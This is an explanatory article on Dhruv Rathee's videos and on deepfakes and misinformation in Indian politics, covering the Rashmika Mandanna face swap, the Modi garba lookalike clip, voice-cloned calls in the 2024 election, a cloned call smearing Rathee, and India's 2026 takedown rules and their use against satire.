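# Dhruv Rathee's videos on deepfakes, misinformation and AI in Indian elections

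## Dhruv Rathee and the Rashmika Mandanna deepfake

Dhruv Rathee is an Indian YouTuber who explains politics, science and social issues in Hindi. He grew up in a small town in the northern state of Haryana, studied engineering in Germany and still lives there. In October 2026 his main channel had 33.2 million subscribers, and his channels together had 42.3 million. What he says about deepfakes matters because his audience is so large. Deepfakes are video, images or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not.

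Dhruv Rathee covered false content well before AI fakes were common. He began in 2014 with a travel vlog, when cheap smartphones and data were bringing huge numbers of Indians online. He soon noticed that people "blindly trusted whatever they saw on YouTube or WhatsApp", he recalls in TIME's *Fact-Checking Indian Media Is Tough. Dhruv Rathee Uses Youtube to Do It*. So he started making Hindi videos that check whatever is trending on Indian social media, and began calling himself a "YouTube educator". In a typical example, a 23-minute video from 2023, he used the government's own data and international sources to argue that the film *The Kerala Story* spread an Islamophobic conspiracy theory. The video led to rape threats against his wife. TIME put him on its Next Generation Leaders list in October 2023, when he had nearly 13 million subscribers. The Mandanna clip appeared on Instagram that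 month.

Rathee is also an open critic of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). In late February 2024 he uploaded "Is India becoming a DICTATORSHIP?", which accused the government of controlling the media and using state agencies against opposition leaders. It had over 24 million views within a few months, according to the German broadcaster DW. *The Age Of Influencers* (Singh, Deka and colleagues, 2024) dates his turn from educator to political critic to January 2024, when a video showed the official in charge of a mayoral election in Chandigarh defacing eight ballot papers, after which the BJP's candidate won. The change was more gradual than that. At 24 he had already described himself to DW as "one-third journalist, one-third activist and one-third YouTuber", and in September 2022 the government had blocked one of his videos over a map of Kashmir.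 By October 2026, when police briefly detained him ahead of a protest in Delhi, few people in India could have thought him neutral. BJP supporters may well discount his warnings about fake political videos because he is one of the party's best-known opponents.

### Kinds of fake

A face swap puts one person's face on footage of another. *Face Deepfakes* (Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps. The software first detects the faces in the footage and in pictures of the person to insert. It then replaces the eyes, nose and mouth in the footage with those of the new person. Finally, it blends in the new face to match the colour and lighting of the rest of the frame.

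The hard part is making the new face follow the old one's expressions. A common tool for this is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The first network compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the picture from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt pictures, often measured as the average squared error, until the numbers capture the face's important features. The software can then use these numbers to draw the new person's features onto the footage. Other systems train one network to generate faces and another to distinguish them from real ones, until the second mostly fails to tell them apart.

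*Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) notes that a face swap largely keeps the motion and scene of the original video. A related technique, face reenactment, keeps the person's identity but changes their expression or mouth movements, so that they seem to say things they never said.

A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, define the technique as copying someone's voice with a text-to-speech system. One component turns written text into a description of the sounds to make, a second adapts them to a given speaker's rhythm, stress and tone colour, and a third turns the result into audio. Some systems need further training on recordings of the target, from a few seconds to five minutes long. Others need no extra training because a component called a speaker encoder extracts the character of the voice from a short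 clip. A person with hours of speech on YouTube has published more than enough material for either kind of system.

An AI avatar is a likeness that software generates from scratch. This matters mostly to people who check videos, because they can usually confirm a face swap or dubbed speech by finding the original footage, and an avatar has none. NewsMeter faced this problem with clips of Rathee in *How pro-BJP accounts are using AI videos of Dhruv Rathee*. Comparing the clips with his existing footage showed that they were not made by altering a real video.

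Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* coined the term "cheapfake" for deceptive media that people make without AI, using cheap, ordinary software or none. Their examples include Photoshop, slowed or speeded footage, real footage in a false context, and lookalikes. Open Magazine's *Damned by Deepfakes* instead applied the word to AI fakes that anyone can make with little effort, and counted the Mandanna video among them. By Paris and Donovan's definition, the video is not a cheapfake, because AI generated the face.

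### The lift video

On 9 October 2023 Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer with about 415,000 Instagram followers, posted a six-second clip of herself stepping into a lift. On 13 October an Instagram fan page posted the same clip with Rashmika Mandanna's face on Patel's body. Mandanna is a South Indian film star who had become famous across the country with the success of *Pushpa: The Rise*. These dates come from the police and the fact-checking site Alt News. Other accounts differ by a few days. The Quint's *Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Row* dates the fan page's post to 18 October.

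The altered clip gathered millions of views over about three weeks without any public outcry. Abhishek Kumar, a journalist at Alt News, made it a national story on 5 November when he posted on X that the woman was Patel, showed the original and called for a legal framework to deal with deepfakes. According to the BBC, as cited in PetaPixel's *India is Rocked by Deepfake Video Scandal Featuring Bollywood Star* (2023), he was the first to report the clip as a fake. The actor Amitabh Bachchan, who had played Mandanna's father in a film, replied the same day that there was "a strong case for legal".

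The evidence was good. Alt News found that in the first frames, as the woman enters the lift, her face is briefly Patel's before it turns into Mandanna's. Presumably the software had not yet detected a face to replace. Patel's account also had other videos of her in the same lift. Alt News could not establish who had edited the video.

Reported view counts for the clip differ partly because they cover different platforms. In early November, Alt News found more than 8.2 million views on the fan account's Instagram post, more than 4.6 million on a Facebook fan page, and about 380,000 on two smaller pages. The Quint also gives 8.2 million for Instagram. On 6 November, Storyboard18's *Rashmika Mandanna deepfake viral video* (2023) reported more than 14 million views, while Rozana Spokesman reported 2.4 million on X alone. Alt News's four counts add up to about 13.2 million, so 14 million is plausible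 as a total across platforms. None of these figures measures how many people were fooled, and some viewers on X will have seen the clip in posts that called it a fake.

Mandanna responded on 6 November. She called the experience "extremely scary", both for herself and for everyone else the technology leaves exposed. She wrote that she had family, friends and well-wishers to support her, but if it had happened at school or college, "I genuinely can't imagine how I could ever tackle this". She asked for urgent action before such identity theft affected more people. Much of the coverage overlooked that the fake had used Patel too. The Free Press Journal's *Zara Patel REACTS After Her Video With Rashmika Mandanna's Face Goes Viral* quotes a statement in which she said that she had no part in the fake, worried about women and girls who now had more reason to fear posting online, and asked people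 to fact-check what they saw. OECD's *Indian Actress Rashmika Mandanna Condemns AI-Generated Deepfake Abuse Targeting Women* (2025) records that Mandanna renewed her call for strict punishment two years later, in December 2025.

The government reminded platforms of their duty to remove such material, while the Delhi Commission for Women complained to the police, who registered a case on 10 November. The charges were forgery, forgery to harm a reputation, and, under the Information Technology Act, identity theft and violation of privacy. The first lead was a 19-year-old from Bihar. According to Oneindia's *Delhi Police Questions Bihar Youth In Rashmika Mandanna's Deepfake Video Case*, police told reporters that the video was first uploaded from his account. Police later arrested someone else.

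On 20 January 2024 Delhi Police announced the arrest of Eemani Naveen, an engineering graduate in his early twenties from Guntur, Andhra Pradesh. Investigators had asked Meta, which owns Instagram, for account details and had gone through more than 500 social media accounts. According to the police account in The Tribune's *Creator of deepfake video of actress Rashmika Mandanna arrested from Andhra's Guntur*, Naveen ran fan pages for three film stars and made the video to attract followers to Mandanna's page, which had the fewest. He learned how to make it from YouTube. The page grew from 90,000 followers to 108,000 in two weeks. When film stars began to condemn the clip, he got scared, deleted it, renamed the page and wiped the relevant data from his devices. The Weekend Leader's *Delhi Police Apprehend Andhra Man Behind Rashmika Mandanna's Viral Deepfak* (2024) adds that he confessed, though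 the police are the only source for this.

Police said that Naveen otherwise posted original, "clean" videos, but The Quint had found at least six more videos on the fan page in November with Mandanna's face on other women's bodies, most of them less convincing. It also found that the page had shared a clip from a larger network of fan accounts, whose anonymous administrator had been selling a face-swap course for 9,999 rupees, soon cut to about 1,039. The administrator claimed to earn 15,000 to 16,000 rupees a month, but nothing from the course, because YouTube had so many free tutorials. Another Mandanna fan page with links to the network had grown from 100 followers to 164,000 in eight weeks.

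Nothing in either account suggests a political motive. As far as anyone has shown, the video that made deepfakes a public issue in India was made to gain followers. It showed a woman in revealing clothes, which is typical of deepfakes. A 2019 study by the firm DeepTrace, cited by The Quint, found that 96 percent of deepfake videos were pornographic and that nearly all of those involved women.

### Modi and the garba clip

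On 17 November 2023, Modi warned reporters at the BJP's headquarters in Delhi that deepfakes could cause a crisis. He said he had seen a video of himself dancing the garba, a folk dance from his home state of Gujarat. "It looked real," he said, adding that he had not danced the garba since school (Deccan Herald, *Deepfakes can create bigger crisis, warns PM Modi*, 2023). He said people in villages and small towns had no means of checking such things. Tandon reported in The Tribune that Modi had asked the makers of ChatGPT to label deepfakes, much as tobacco packets carry a health warning.

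Modi was right that he was not the dancer, but the clip was not a deepfake. It showed Vikas Mahante, who makes public appearances as Modi's lookalike, filmed at a Diwali event in the London borough of Harrow on 4 or 5 November. Gandhi (2023) had established this in *Video of Narendra Modi Lookalike Viral As PM Doing Garba*, published by the fact-checking site BOOM on 9 November, eight days before Modi spoke. She matched the clothes and background to a video on Mahante's Instagram page, found an invitation with his photograph on it, and then asked him. "The person in the viral video is me," he told her. He said so again after Modi's speech, in *PM doppelganger says it's him in garba clip* (Naik, 2023). The mistake has persisted, and Waghre (2026) still had to point out in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* that the video was not synthetic.

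The clip did mislead people. Alt News found several posts on X that presented the dancer as Modi and praised his moves, with between 14,000 and 27,000 views each. Footage of a lookalike with a false caption is a cheapfake by Paris and Donovan's definition. But viewers who had spent the past few days reading about Mandanna had a newer explanation, the deepfake, and some suggested it before Modi did. Gandhi quotes one person who asked in a post whether this was the prime minister, his lookalike or a deepfake.

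Looking for traces of AI would not have answered that question. Detection software might have flagged the lift video. It should have passed the garba clip, which was genuine footage, and a viewer could easily have taken that result as proof that the man dancing was Modi. Finding out who had posted the footage first, and where they had filmed it, settled both cases.

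## What Rathee's videos say and what they ask for

Rathee checks claims for a living, but there is no known video or post in which he discusses the Mandanna case or asks for rules on deepfakes. In the six weeks after the story broke, he posted videos on topics including the politics of the cricket World Cup, nuclear submarines, an unreleased OpenAI system and Korean pop culture, according to LunarCrush, a site that tracks social-media accounts. His videos on AI deal with other dangers, such as lost jobs. When he discusses political deception, he mainly criticizes WhatsApp messages and feature films, both of which can be made without AI.

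### The videos on AI

Rathee's *The Truth about Artificial Intelligence and ChatGPT* came out on 16 July 2023, three months before the Mandanna clip, and has had more than 12.7 million views. Its description lists three questions: whether AI will overtake human abilities, whether it threatens humanity's existence, and what it will do to jobs. The list doesn't include fakes of real people, though the description mentions Midjourney, a program that makes pictures from written instructions. Above the questions, the description advertises Rathee's ChatGPT course at 41 percent off for the first 1,000 buyers. Learning to use AI is a sensible response to the fear of losing work to it, but selling the course gives Rathee a commercial interest in that fear.

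His next big AI video, "Mystery of Q-Star", appeared on 1 December 2023, two weeks after Modi's warning about deepfakes. It covers the sacking and return of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The description blames the upheaval on a system called Q*, which the title calls "The AI which threatens Humanity". This was a far more remote danger than the face swaps India was arguing about at the time.

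In "The DARK Side of ChatGPT", from 14 December 2025, Rathee asks whether everyday tools such as ChatGPT and Google Maps weaken memory and critical thinking. The video's description opens by promoting AI Fiesta, an app that bundles nine or more AI models, with the line "This AI will make you smarter".

Two smaller items come closer to media literacy, the skill of judging where media comes from and whether to believe it. In September 2024 Rathee made a video about why some Americans think the Earth is flat and the mental biases that help pseudoscience spread. By January 2026 the descriptions of some of his short videos linked to a page on his website where he promises to list any factual mistakes.

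### The "WhatsApp Mafia" video

Rathee made his fullest argument about propaganda in a video titled "How Millions of Indians were BRAINWASHED", during India's general (Lok Sabha) election of April to June 2024. The video had close to 12 million views by 25 April. The Wire's *Dhruv Rathee’s Viral Video Lists ‘4 Stages’* describes its argument in detail.

Rathee imagines a "Lies Factory" with four departments, each of which prepares people for the next. The first promotes pride by spreading flattering, exaggerated claims about Indian culture and history, with no hatred in them yet. The second adds grievance by claiming that "they" ruled over us for centuries and kept us from greatness. Rathee argues that this leads easily to the third department, fear, where misinformation has most of its effect. This department presents Muslims and Christians as a threat, and then the opposition parties, the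 billionaire George Soros, Pakistan and China. The fourth presents Modi as the saviour.

He compares this with how Hitler used film and radio, instead of WhatsApp, to turn Germans against Jews, and how Zia-ul-Haq, a former military ruler of Pakistan, turned Sunni Muslims against Hindus, Christians and Shias. He adds that Savarkar and Golwalkar, two founding figures of Hindu nationalism, admired Hitler.

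The description of what the messages contain is easy to check. Anyone in a large family WhatsApp group could sort a month of political forwards into the four categories and count how many don't fit. Showing that somebody planned the sequence is much harder, because it would take evidence about who wrote the messages and in what order people received them. Historical parallels show at most that other governments have done something similar.

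Very little of this depends on fake footage. Exaggeration can stir pride and grievance, and a true story told without its context can frighten people. Deepfakes would fit well into the third department, but the other three could continue unchanged if deepfakes disappeared from WhatsApp.

On 12 May, with voting still under way, Rathee applied the idea in "Reality of Narendra Modi" to a single story, that Modi is a self-made man who began by selling tea at a railway station. In the video's description, which also links to his own WhatsApp channel, Rathee blames the story's spread on "WhatsApp University", a mocking Indian name for what people learn from forwarded messages.

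### What he asks viewers to do

Rathee's remedy in the "WhatsApp Mafia" video is "Mission 100", in which viewers would circulate messages that expose the brainwashing. He argues that 15 million committed people far outweigh the paid "IT cells" that spread political messages online. He had made a more specific request in an interview with the journalist Karan Thapar on 12 April, saying that each of his 25 million followers should share his video with 100 people, who would then vote the government out.

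People can certainly act on that, but the numbers are doubtful. If 15 million people each reached 100 others, the total would be 1.5 billion, which is more than the roughly one billion people online in India (Hairsine, 2026, *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*). Since friends and relatives share contacts, many people would get the same video repeatedly while others would never see it.

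The bigger problem is that Mission 100 relies on people believing a message because of who forwarded it, which is also what makes WhatsApp propaganda work. It gives recipients no way to tell a true message from a false one, so it would not have helped anyone work out who was dancing in the garba clip. A BJP supporter could follow the same instructions with a different video. Rathee was open about wanting to change the government, and the plan makes sense as a campaign tactic.

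Rathee gives viewers better advice about films. In a long interview, Learn By KK Create's *Dhruv Rathee Exposes BJP IT Cell, Propaganda Films, Godi Media*, he discusses *Dhurandhar*, a hit film that he considers pro-BJP. According to a machine-made English transcript, he says that he never asked for a boycott and waited three weeks after the film's release to publish his video about it. He wanted people to enjoy the film as entertainment but "not believe the events shown in the film". He thinks he succeeded, inferring from the view count that roughly everyone who saw the film also saw his video. But a view count doesn't show who the viewers were or whether they changed their minds.

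Still, the advice is sound, and it allows the film to stay in cinemas. But it doesn't include a method for separating the real events in a film from the invented ones. Rathee has used such a method himself, for instance when he compared the claims of *The Kerala Story* with government data, so a regular viewer may learn it from his example.

He has much less to say about what platforms should do. In the "WhatsApp Mafia" video, he complains that the operation has "become a monster" because nobody stopped the people behind the messages, but he doesn't specify who should have stopped them or under what law. A general duty to remove false content would have little effect on WhatsApp, because its encryption lets only the sender and recipients read messages.

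### India's rules, 2023 to 2026

When the government reminded platforms of their duties after the Mandanna clip, it relied mainly on the IT Rules, made under the Information Technology Act, which set out what online platforms must do about unlawful content. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister for information technology, said platforms had 36 hours to remove misinformation and could otherwise end up in court, according to Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar Reacts Strongly To ‘Deepfake’ Video*. NDTV's report on the reminder, *3 Years Jail, 1 Lakh Fine* (2023), gives the penalties in its headline as three years in prison and a fine of 100,000 rupees.

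New rules took more than two years to arrive. In October 2025 the government published a draft that would have required AI-made content to carry a label covering at least a tenth of the picture or, for audio, the first tenth of the running time. The final version, which took effect on 20 February 2026, was less strict, according to Manifest Media's *Indian government tightens IT rules, slashes down social media takedown time* (2026). Platforms must now label AI content clearly and remove unlawful content within three hours of an official notice, down from 36. The three-hour deadline applies to all unlawful content, including content made without AI.

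There is a real case for such rules. *The Digital Mirage* (Kashyap, 2025), a study of Indian law on deepfakes, describes them as a threat to personal dignity, democracy and social harmony. Yet the new deadline would have done little for Mandanna, because it runs from when the authorities notify a platform, and her clip was online for about three weeks before it caused any outcry. A label could have worked from the first day, but only if the maker had added it or Instagram had recognised the face swap. The maker had little reason to label the clip as fake, since he wanted it to attract followers.

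A short deadline matters more when a clip spreads quickly. In mid-March 2026, a one-minute video by the comedian Pulkit Mani gained 16 million views in under 48 hours. If it had been a malicious deepfake and a platform had taken its full 36 hours to act, most of the audience would have seen it by then.

In the video, Mani did an impression of Modi meeting foreign leaders. Within 72 hours it was unavailable in India after an order under the new rules, according to The Wire's *The Limits of Creativity in Modi's Creator Economy*. The government defends the rules as protection against deepfakes, but this video was not a deepfake. Mani says he now hardly makes political videos.

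Other cases follow the same pattern. In OPB's *India cracks down on satirists* (2026), Prateek Waghre, an internet policy researcher at the Tech Global Institute, says that the blocked material is "really stuff that's critical of the government" and that most users never learn the reason. The blocked accounts included those of journalists, satirists and an opposition legislator. Deepak Kumar, who runs a rationalist channel, lost an Instagram account with about 160,000 followers after he criticised the chief minister of Goa, and has challenged the suspension in the Delhi High Court. In its statement *India*, the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) protests against the removal of a journalists' video about land set aside for a data centre.

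Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, explains why platforms comply with orders. Under "safe harbour", they are not liable for what their users post as long as they follow the rules. A company that resists an order risks losing that protection across its whole business for the sake of one user. Gupta calls this "censorship by outsourcing". He was speaking about further amendments, proposed in 2026, which would make platforms follow government advisories as well, but the current rules already create this incentive. Three hours also leaves a company hardly any time to ask a lawyer whether an order is valid.

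In October 2026, a case in Delhi showed both the need for a takedown power and its danger. Police arrested a 24-year-old man for allegedly circulating an AI-generated video in which an officer appeared to sexually assault a woman. Few people would defend such a fake. But The Siasat Daily's *Delhi Police seeks removal of 'misleading' protest posts* (2026) reports that police also asked a platform to remove 11 posts and videos that showed police action at protests, which police called misleading. If the footage was real, the public had a strong interest in seeing it.

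Rathee shares the critics' worry. In May 2026 he wrote that the government had "misused the IT Act" to block a satirical reel about Modi with 16 million views, and that anyone who praises Modi gets support while comedy about him disappears. Daily Times' *Dhruv Rathee alleges India blocked viral satire reel* (2026) describes the reel as Rathee's own, but the subject and view count match Mani's, so he was probably sharing Mani's work. He promised to upload the reel again and, as before, asked people to download it and forward it widely on WhatsApp. He criticized the Act and the government's use of it but did not mention the deepfake rules. A person could agree with everything he wrote and still want a narrow law against fakes like the one of Mandanna.

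Rathee also has a personal stake. The government blocked one of his videos in 2022, and in the summer of 2026 he lost another, published on 21 March, after a lawyer, Amita Sachdeva, complained that it insulted Hindu deities. YouTube's complaints officer found no breach of the site's guidelines, so Sachdeva appealed to a committee set up by the central government. On 15 July the committee told Google, which owns YouTube, to take the video down within 24 hours. Google withheld it only in India, according to News Arena's *Dhruv Rathee’s YouTube video withheld in India, Google tells HC* (2026). The dispute had nothing to do with AI. It took nearly four months from appeal to order, and YouTube and the committee at least had time to look at the complaint.

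### The London protest pictures

On 17 October 2026 Rathee spoke to hundreds of people at a London protest against India's election chief over alleged "vote theft". Khan (2026) reports in *Dhruv Rathee addresses Indian 'Vote Theft' Protest in London* that Modi's supporters held a rival rally nearby. By the next day people on X were using pictures of Pakistani flags to discredit the protesters.

One was a cheapfake, a 46-second video of Pakistani and Bangladeshi flags supposedly filmed at the protest. Geo News' *Fact-check* (2026) traced it to an event on 15 August, where the singer Amir Hashmi had brought Indians and Pakistanis together to celebrate both countries' independence. Hashmi had posted other videos of the event and confirmed the date. Geo News is a Pakistani broadcaster, but readers can check the evidence on Hashmi's Instagram page. Geo News' correspondent in Britain also said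 no Pakistani flags were visible at Rathee's protest.

The other picture showed a man of Indian origin who lives in Britain. Someone had allegedly used AI to put a Pakistani flag in his hands. Rathee accused the YouTube duo Abhi and Niyu of "spreading fake news once again" over protest images they had shared on X. He called them the "Charanvandana couple", after a word for bowing at someone's feet, and asked: "Do you get orders from BJP directly to defame Indian citizens like this?" The quotations come from *Dhruv Rathee Hits Back At Youtuber Duo Abhi And Niyu* (Ameesha S, 2026). No reply from the duo is known.

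Rathee may well be right that someone altered the image. Geo News's findings make the claims about Pakistani flags look baseless, but they concern a different piece of media and cannot show that anyone altered this one. Comparing the man's original photograph with the version containing the flag would show it. Rathee's quoted words include no such comparison and no evidence that the BJP gave anyone orders.

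## AI fakes in the 2024 election and fakes of Rathee himself

AI fakes were a small part of the false content fact-checkers examined during the 2024 Lok Sabha election. One of them was a cloned phone call that smeared Rathee just before Delhi voted. AI fakes have since become much more common, and in 2026 pro-BJP accounts spread AI avatars of Rathee praising Modi.

### Film stars, dead leaders and phone calls

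The best-known fakes of the campaign appeared in mid-April, just before voting began. In a 30-second clip, the Bollywood star Aamir Khan seemed to say that Modi had broken his promises. Another star, Ranveer Singh, seemed to make similar complaints in a 41-second clip. Both clips ended with the symbol and slogan of Congress, the main opposition party. Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya found in *Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election* that the clips had more than half a million views within about a week. Singh had praised Modi in the original footage, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI and deepfakes played a big role in India’s elections*.

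Most of those views came from a post of the Singh clip by Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson. Her post had 438,000 views, and X had marked it as manipulated media. Paul told Reuters that she had taken the man for a lookalike, the opposite of Modi's mistake over the garba clip. Khan went to the police. Reuters could not establish who had made either video, though the Congress symbol shows that they were meant to help the party.

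Parties also used AI openly, mostly to promote their own side. In February 2024 the AIADMK, a party in Tamil Nadu, posted a minute-long video that recreated its dead leader J. Jayalalithaa. Her late rival M. Karunanidhi was also recreated, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024). A Congress politician, Vijay Vasanth, used a two-minute clip in which an AI recreation of his dead father asked for votes and said "even though my body left you all, my soul is still around". The BJP set a montage of Modi's achievements to the synthetic voice of a dead singer, Mahendra Kapoor, as Index on Censorship reported. While Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, was in custody, workers from his Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) released his messages in a cloned voice, labelled as AI.

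The phone calls probably reached far more people. Nieman Lab quotes a WIRED report that campaigns made more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began. WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes* (2024) describes Shakti Singh Rathore, a BJP politician in Rajasthan, sitting nervously in front of a green screen to be cloned. *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) puts the cost of his personalised calls and videos at $24,000 for 1.2 million people, or two cents each. The calls and videos carried no notice that they were AI-generated.

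Unlike Rathore, the voters who answered the phone had not agreed to any of this. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who cloned Rathore, runs a synthetic-media company and calls himself "The Indian Deepfaker". He showed Tech Policy Press a newer kind of call, in which the clone converses with the voter, and said such systems were "a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes".

Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, sort this kind of material by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the result flatters or attacks its subject. They keep the word "deepfake" for fakes that are both hidden and hostile. The Khan clip fits that definition, but the message from Vasanth's father does not. The researchers interviewed 37 people in India just after the election, including consultants, influencers and fact-checkers, and heard of few deepfakes in this sense but a great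 deal of the other kinds of material.

Fear of the law was one reason. Jadoun told the researchers that the Mandanna coverage, and Modi's remarks after it, had made him think his business was over. He stopped making deepfakes for a time and later put a visible watermark on his work. Another consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, made an AI picture of a candidate "more cartoony" so that nobody would take it for a photograph, and said it still delivered its message. But these are people who agreed to be interviewed. Someone who makes hostile fakes anonymously has less to fear and is less likely to agree.

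### How much of the false content was AI

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes during the election with Itisaar, a detection tool his department had built for the purpose. It processed only 800 to 1,000 over three months, he told Rebelo (2024) in *Deepfakes Underwhelm As Political Parties Rely On Cheap AI Voice Clones*.

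Fact-checkers' counts were also low. Of the 258 election fact-checks BOOM published between March and May, 12 (just under 5 percent) concerned AI content, according to *2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024). Nine of the 12 were voice clones. Another 111 fact-checks concerned old or unrelated pictures and videos, and 53 concerned cropped or edited media. The Shakti Collective, a Google-backed project in which more than 300 journalists shared their checks, put AI's share at 2 percent. Kiran Garimella, who studies WhatsApp in India at Rutgers University, guessed "maybe 1%" in Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024).

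A cheapfake of Amit Shah, the home minister, caused more trouble than most of the AI clips. In it he seemed to say that the BJP would abolish the quotas that reserve jobs and college places for disadvantaged castes. Somebody had edited a 2023 speech in which he promised to end a quota for Muslims in the state of Telangana. Pratik Sinha of Alt News told Context that people recognise a digitally resurrected leader as propaganda but are more likely to believe a real video with a false label. This is plausible, since the footage in a mislabelled video is real and has no signs of fakery to notice.

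The figures from the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU), a fact-checking project, are vaguer. In March 2024 it opened a WhatsApp tipline for the public to send in suspicious audio and video. In *Year of elections*, the unit's head, Raina (2024), gives the total only as "hundreds" of unique files. That is very few for a country with nearly a billion voters, though most of them had probably never heard of the tipline. When at least three detection tools point to AI, the unit passes the file to outside experts and then publishes a report.

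Accounts of what people sent in seem to conflict. Raina told Context that most of it was made with simple methods. Singh (2024) reports in *How is WhatsApp’s tipline helping combat deepfakes in India* that most of the manipulated files were real videos in which AI had changed the speaker's words. The two most likely use different labels. Raina counts a video with an AI voice and crudely edited pictures as a cheapfake, whereas Paris and Donovan's cheapfakes involve no AI. The slogan "cheapfakes, not deepfakes" therefore obscures some of the AI use in the DAU's case, but not in BOOM's, because BOOM counted voice clones as AI.

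These figures count only what fact-checkers chose to examine or what people sent them, and each item counts once, however many people saw it. They are least reliable for WhatsApp, where outsiders see only what a group member passes on. Garimella said that 40 percent of the viral content people forward there has already been fact-checked many times but keeps spreading.

They also leave out AI content that makes no checkable claim. Fact-checkers had no reason to count an authorised call from Rathore's clone. The BJP ran what Rebelo calls a sprawling network of shadow pages, whose satirical AI videos of rivals escaped fact-checking. AI text is even harder to spot. An influencer told Daepp and colleagues that operators used ChatGPT to vary the captions in paid hashtag campaigns, because fact-checkers notice when hundreds of accounts post the same words.

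Nobody has measured whether any of this changed votes. Dhanuraj and colleagues collected 62 AI-related cases from 1,536 news articles and concluded that AI had not necessarily done the serious damage some people feared. But they also complained that parties disclosed very little, and news articles can't show what voters would have done otherwise.

Surveys of exposure are much more alarming. McAfee found in 2024 that nearly 75 percent of Indians had come across deepfake content, and that one in four had seen a political deepfake they later realised was fake, according to NewsMeter. McAfee sells security software, so it benefits when people worry about deepfakes. Its result could still be accurate, since three quarters of people can have seen at least one deepfake even if deepfakes make up only 2 percent of the false content in circulation. The survey also relies on people to judge what they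 saw, so it misses the deepfakes they believed were real and may include real videos they wrongly thought were fake.

### The "leaked" call with Swati Maliwal

Swati Maliwal, an AAP member of the upper house of parliament, accused Kejriwal's aide Bibhav Kumar of assaulting her at the chief minister's residence on 13 May 2024. Police arrested Kumar on 18 May. He denied the charge. Rathee published a video questioning Maliwal's account on 22 May, three days before Delhi voted.

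In the days before the vote, a recording of a phone call between Maliwal and Rathee spread on X and Facebook. Maliwal's voice says that the assault took place in front of Kejriwal and his wife. Rathee's voice says that AAP has asked him to make a video about it. She tells him not to defend the party and warns him twice that it will trap him too. He then says that his payments come directly from the UK, according to The Quint's *Deepfake Tech Used to Create This Call*. The recording made Kejriwal look like a witness to the assault and Rathee like a paid propagandist. One caption claimed that Rathee makes videos "on the agenda of the opposition".

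The timing suited anyone who wanted to hurt AAP in Delhi or answer Rathee's video while people were still talking about it. One post on X had more than 91,600 views. BOOM published its fact-check on 29 May and the website Logically Facts followed on 30 May, both after Delhi had voted.

Adhikari (2024), in *‘AI-generated, fake’*, notes that Rathee's voice oddly repeats the name "Arvind" seven seconds into the recording. Chowdhury (2024), in *Viral Phone Call Between Swati Maliwal And Dhruv Rathee Is A Deepfake*, points out that two seconds later there is a jump-cut and Maliwal's voice overlaps with itself. Maliwal had also said publicly that Rathee did not answer her calls. Because a jump-cut could also come from shortening a real recording, the fact-checkers turned to detection software.

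Itisaar classified the audio as fake with high confidence, and Vatsa confirmed the result. The non-profit WITNESS ran it through DeepMedia's detectors and found signs of AI manipulation at several points. Contrails AI, a Bangalore start-up, found patterns of cloning in both voices. The DAU also used Contrails, along with tools from Loccus and TrueMedia. TrueMedia's overall verdict was "highly suspicious". Two of its tests gave scores of 99 and 100 percent, but a third, for AI-generated audio, gave 9 percent. The Quint took the low score to mean that the clip was not entirely AI-made, but the test may simply have missed the fake. A fact-checker who ran only that test could have declared the call genuine.

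The best evidence came from ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software. Its classifier showed that the audio was very probably made with ElevenLabs software. The company then told the DAU it had identified the customer responsible and banned the account. A company's record of who made a file is much stronger evidence than a detector's score. The Quint's report doesn't name the customer, so it leaves open who was behind the call and whether anyone paid for it.

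Making it would have taken little money or skill. Jadoun told Rebelo that a ten-year-old could produce a call like it, and that websites would clone ten voices for less than five dollars. A face swap needed one photograph, a target video and under three minutes. He said he had stopped taking political work after the second phase of voting because of what parties were asking for, and that they didn't need companies like his for "unethical things" anyway. He had an obvious interest in distancing his business from such fakes, but his description of the tools is easy to check.

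Fact-checkers found few fakes, even though they were cheap to make. Vatsa attributes this to the difficulty of making convincing video, with lips matched to speech, in Hindi and other Indian languages, because developers had concentrated on English. A cloned voice on a bad phone line doesn't require lip-syncing, which is consistent with BOOM's count, where voice clones outnumbered other deepfakes by three to one. Vatsa's explanation also implies that fake videos would probably become more common once the software improved.

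### What changed after 2024

AI fakes have since risen sharply as a share of fact-checks. AI content made up 219 of BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, or 20.5 percent, up from 8.35 percent in 2024 (Chowdhury, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Elections explain only part of the 2024 figure, since investment and health scams were also among the main subjects (BOOM, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Misinformation Peaked In 2024*, 2025). Alt News checked 39 AI images and videos in 2025, up from seven in 2024 (Alt News, *Year in review*, 2026), but these were only 8 percent of its 486 fact-checks in 2025 (Alt News, *Political misinformation in 2025*, 2026). The gap between the two sites shows how much the figures depend on what each one chooses to check, but both saw a steep rise.

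Official party accounts also posted AI videos. In January 2025 AAP, an opposition party, shared a tour of Modi's supposed "royal palace" that still had the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In September 2025 the BJP in Assam posted a 31-second AI video that showed the state overrun by Muslims and presented this as "Assam without BJP". It had about 5 million views before the party deleted it. A detector would add little in either case, because the palace video was already watermarked and the Assam video could frighten even people who knew it was AI.

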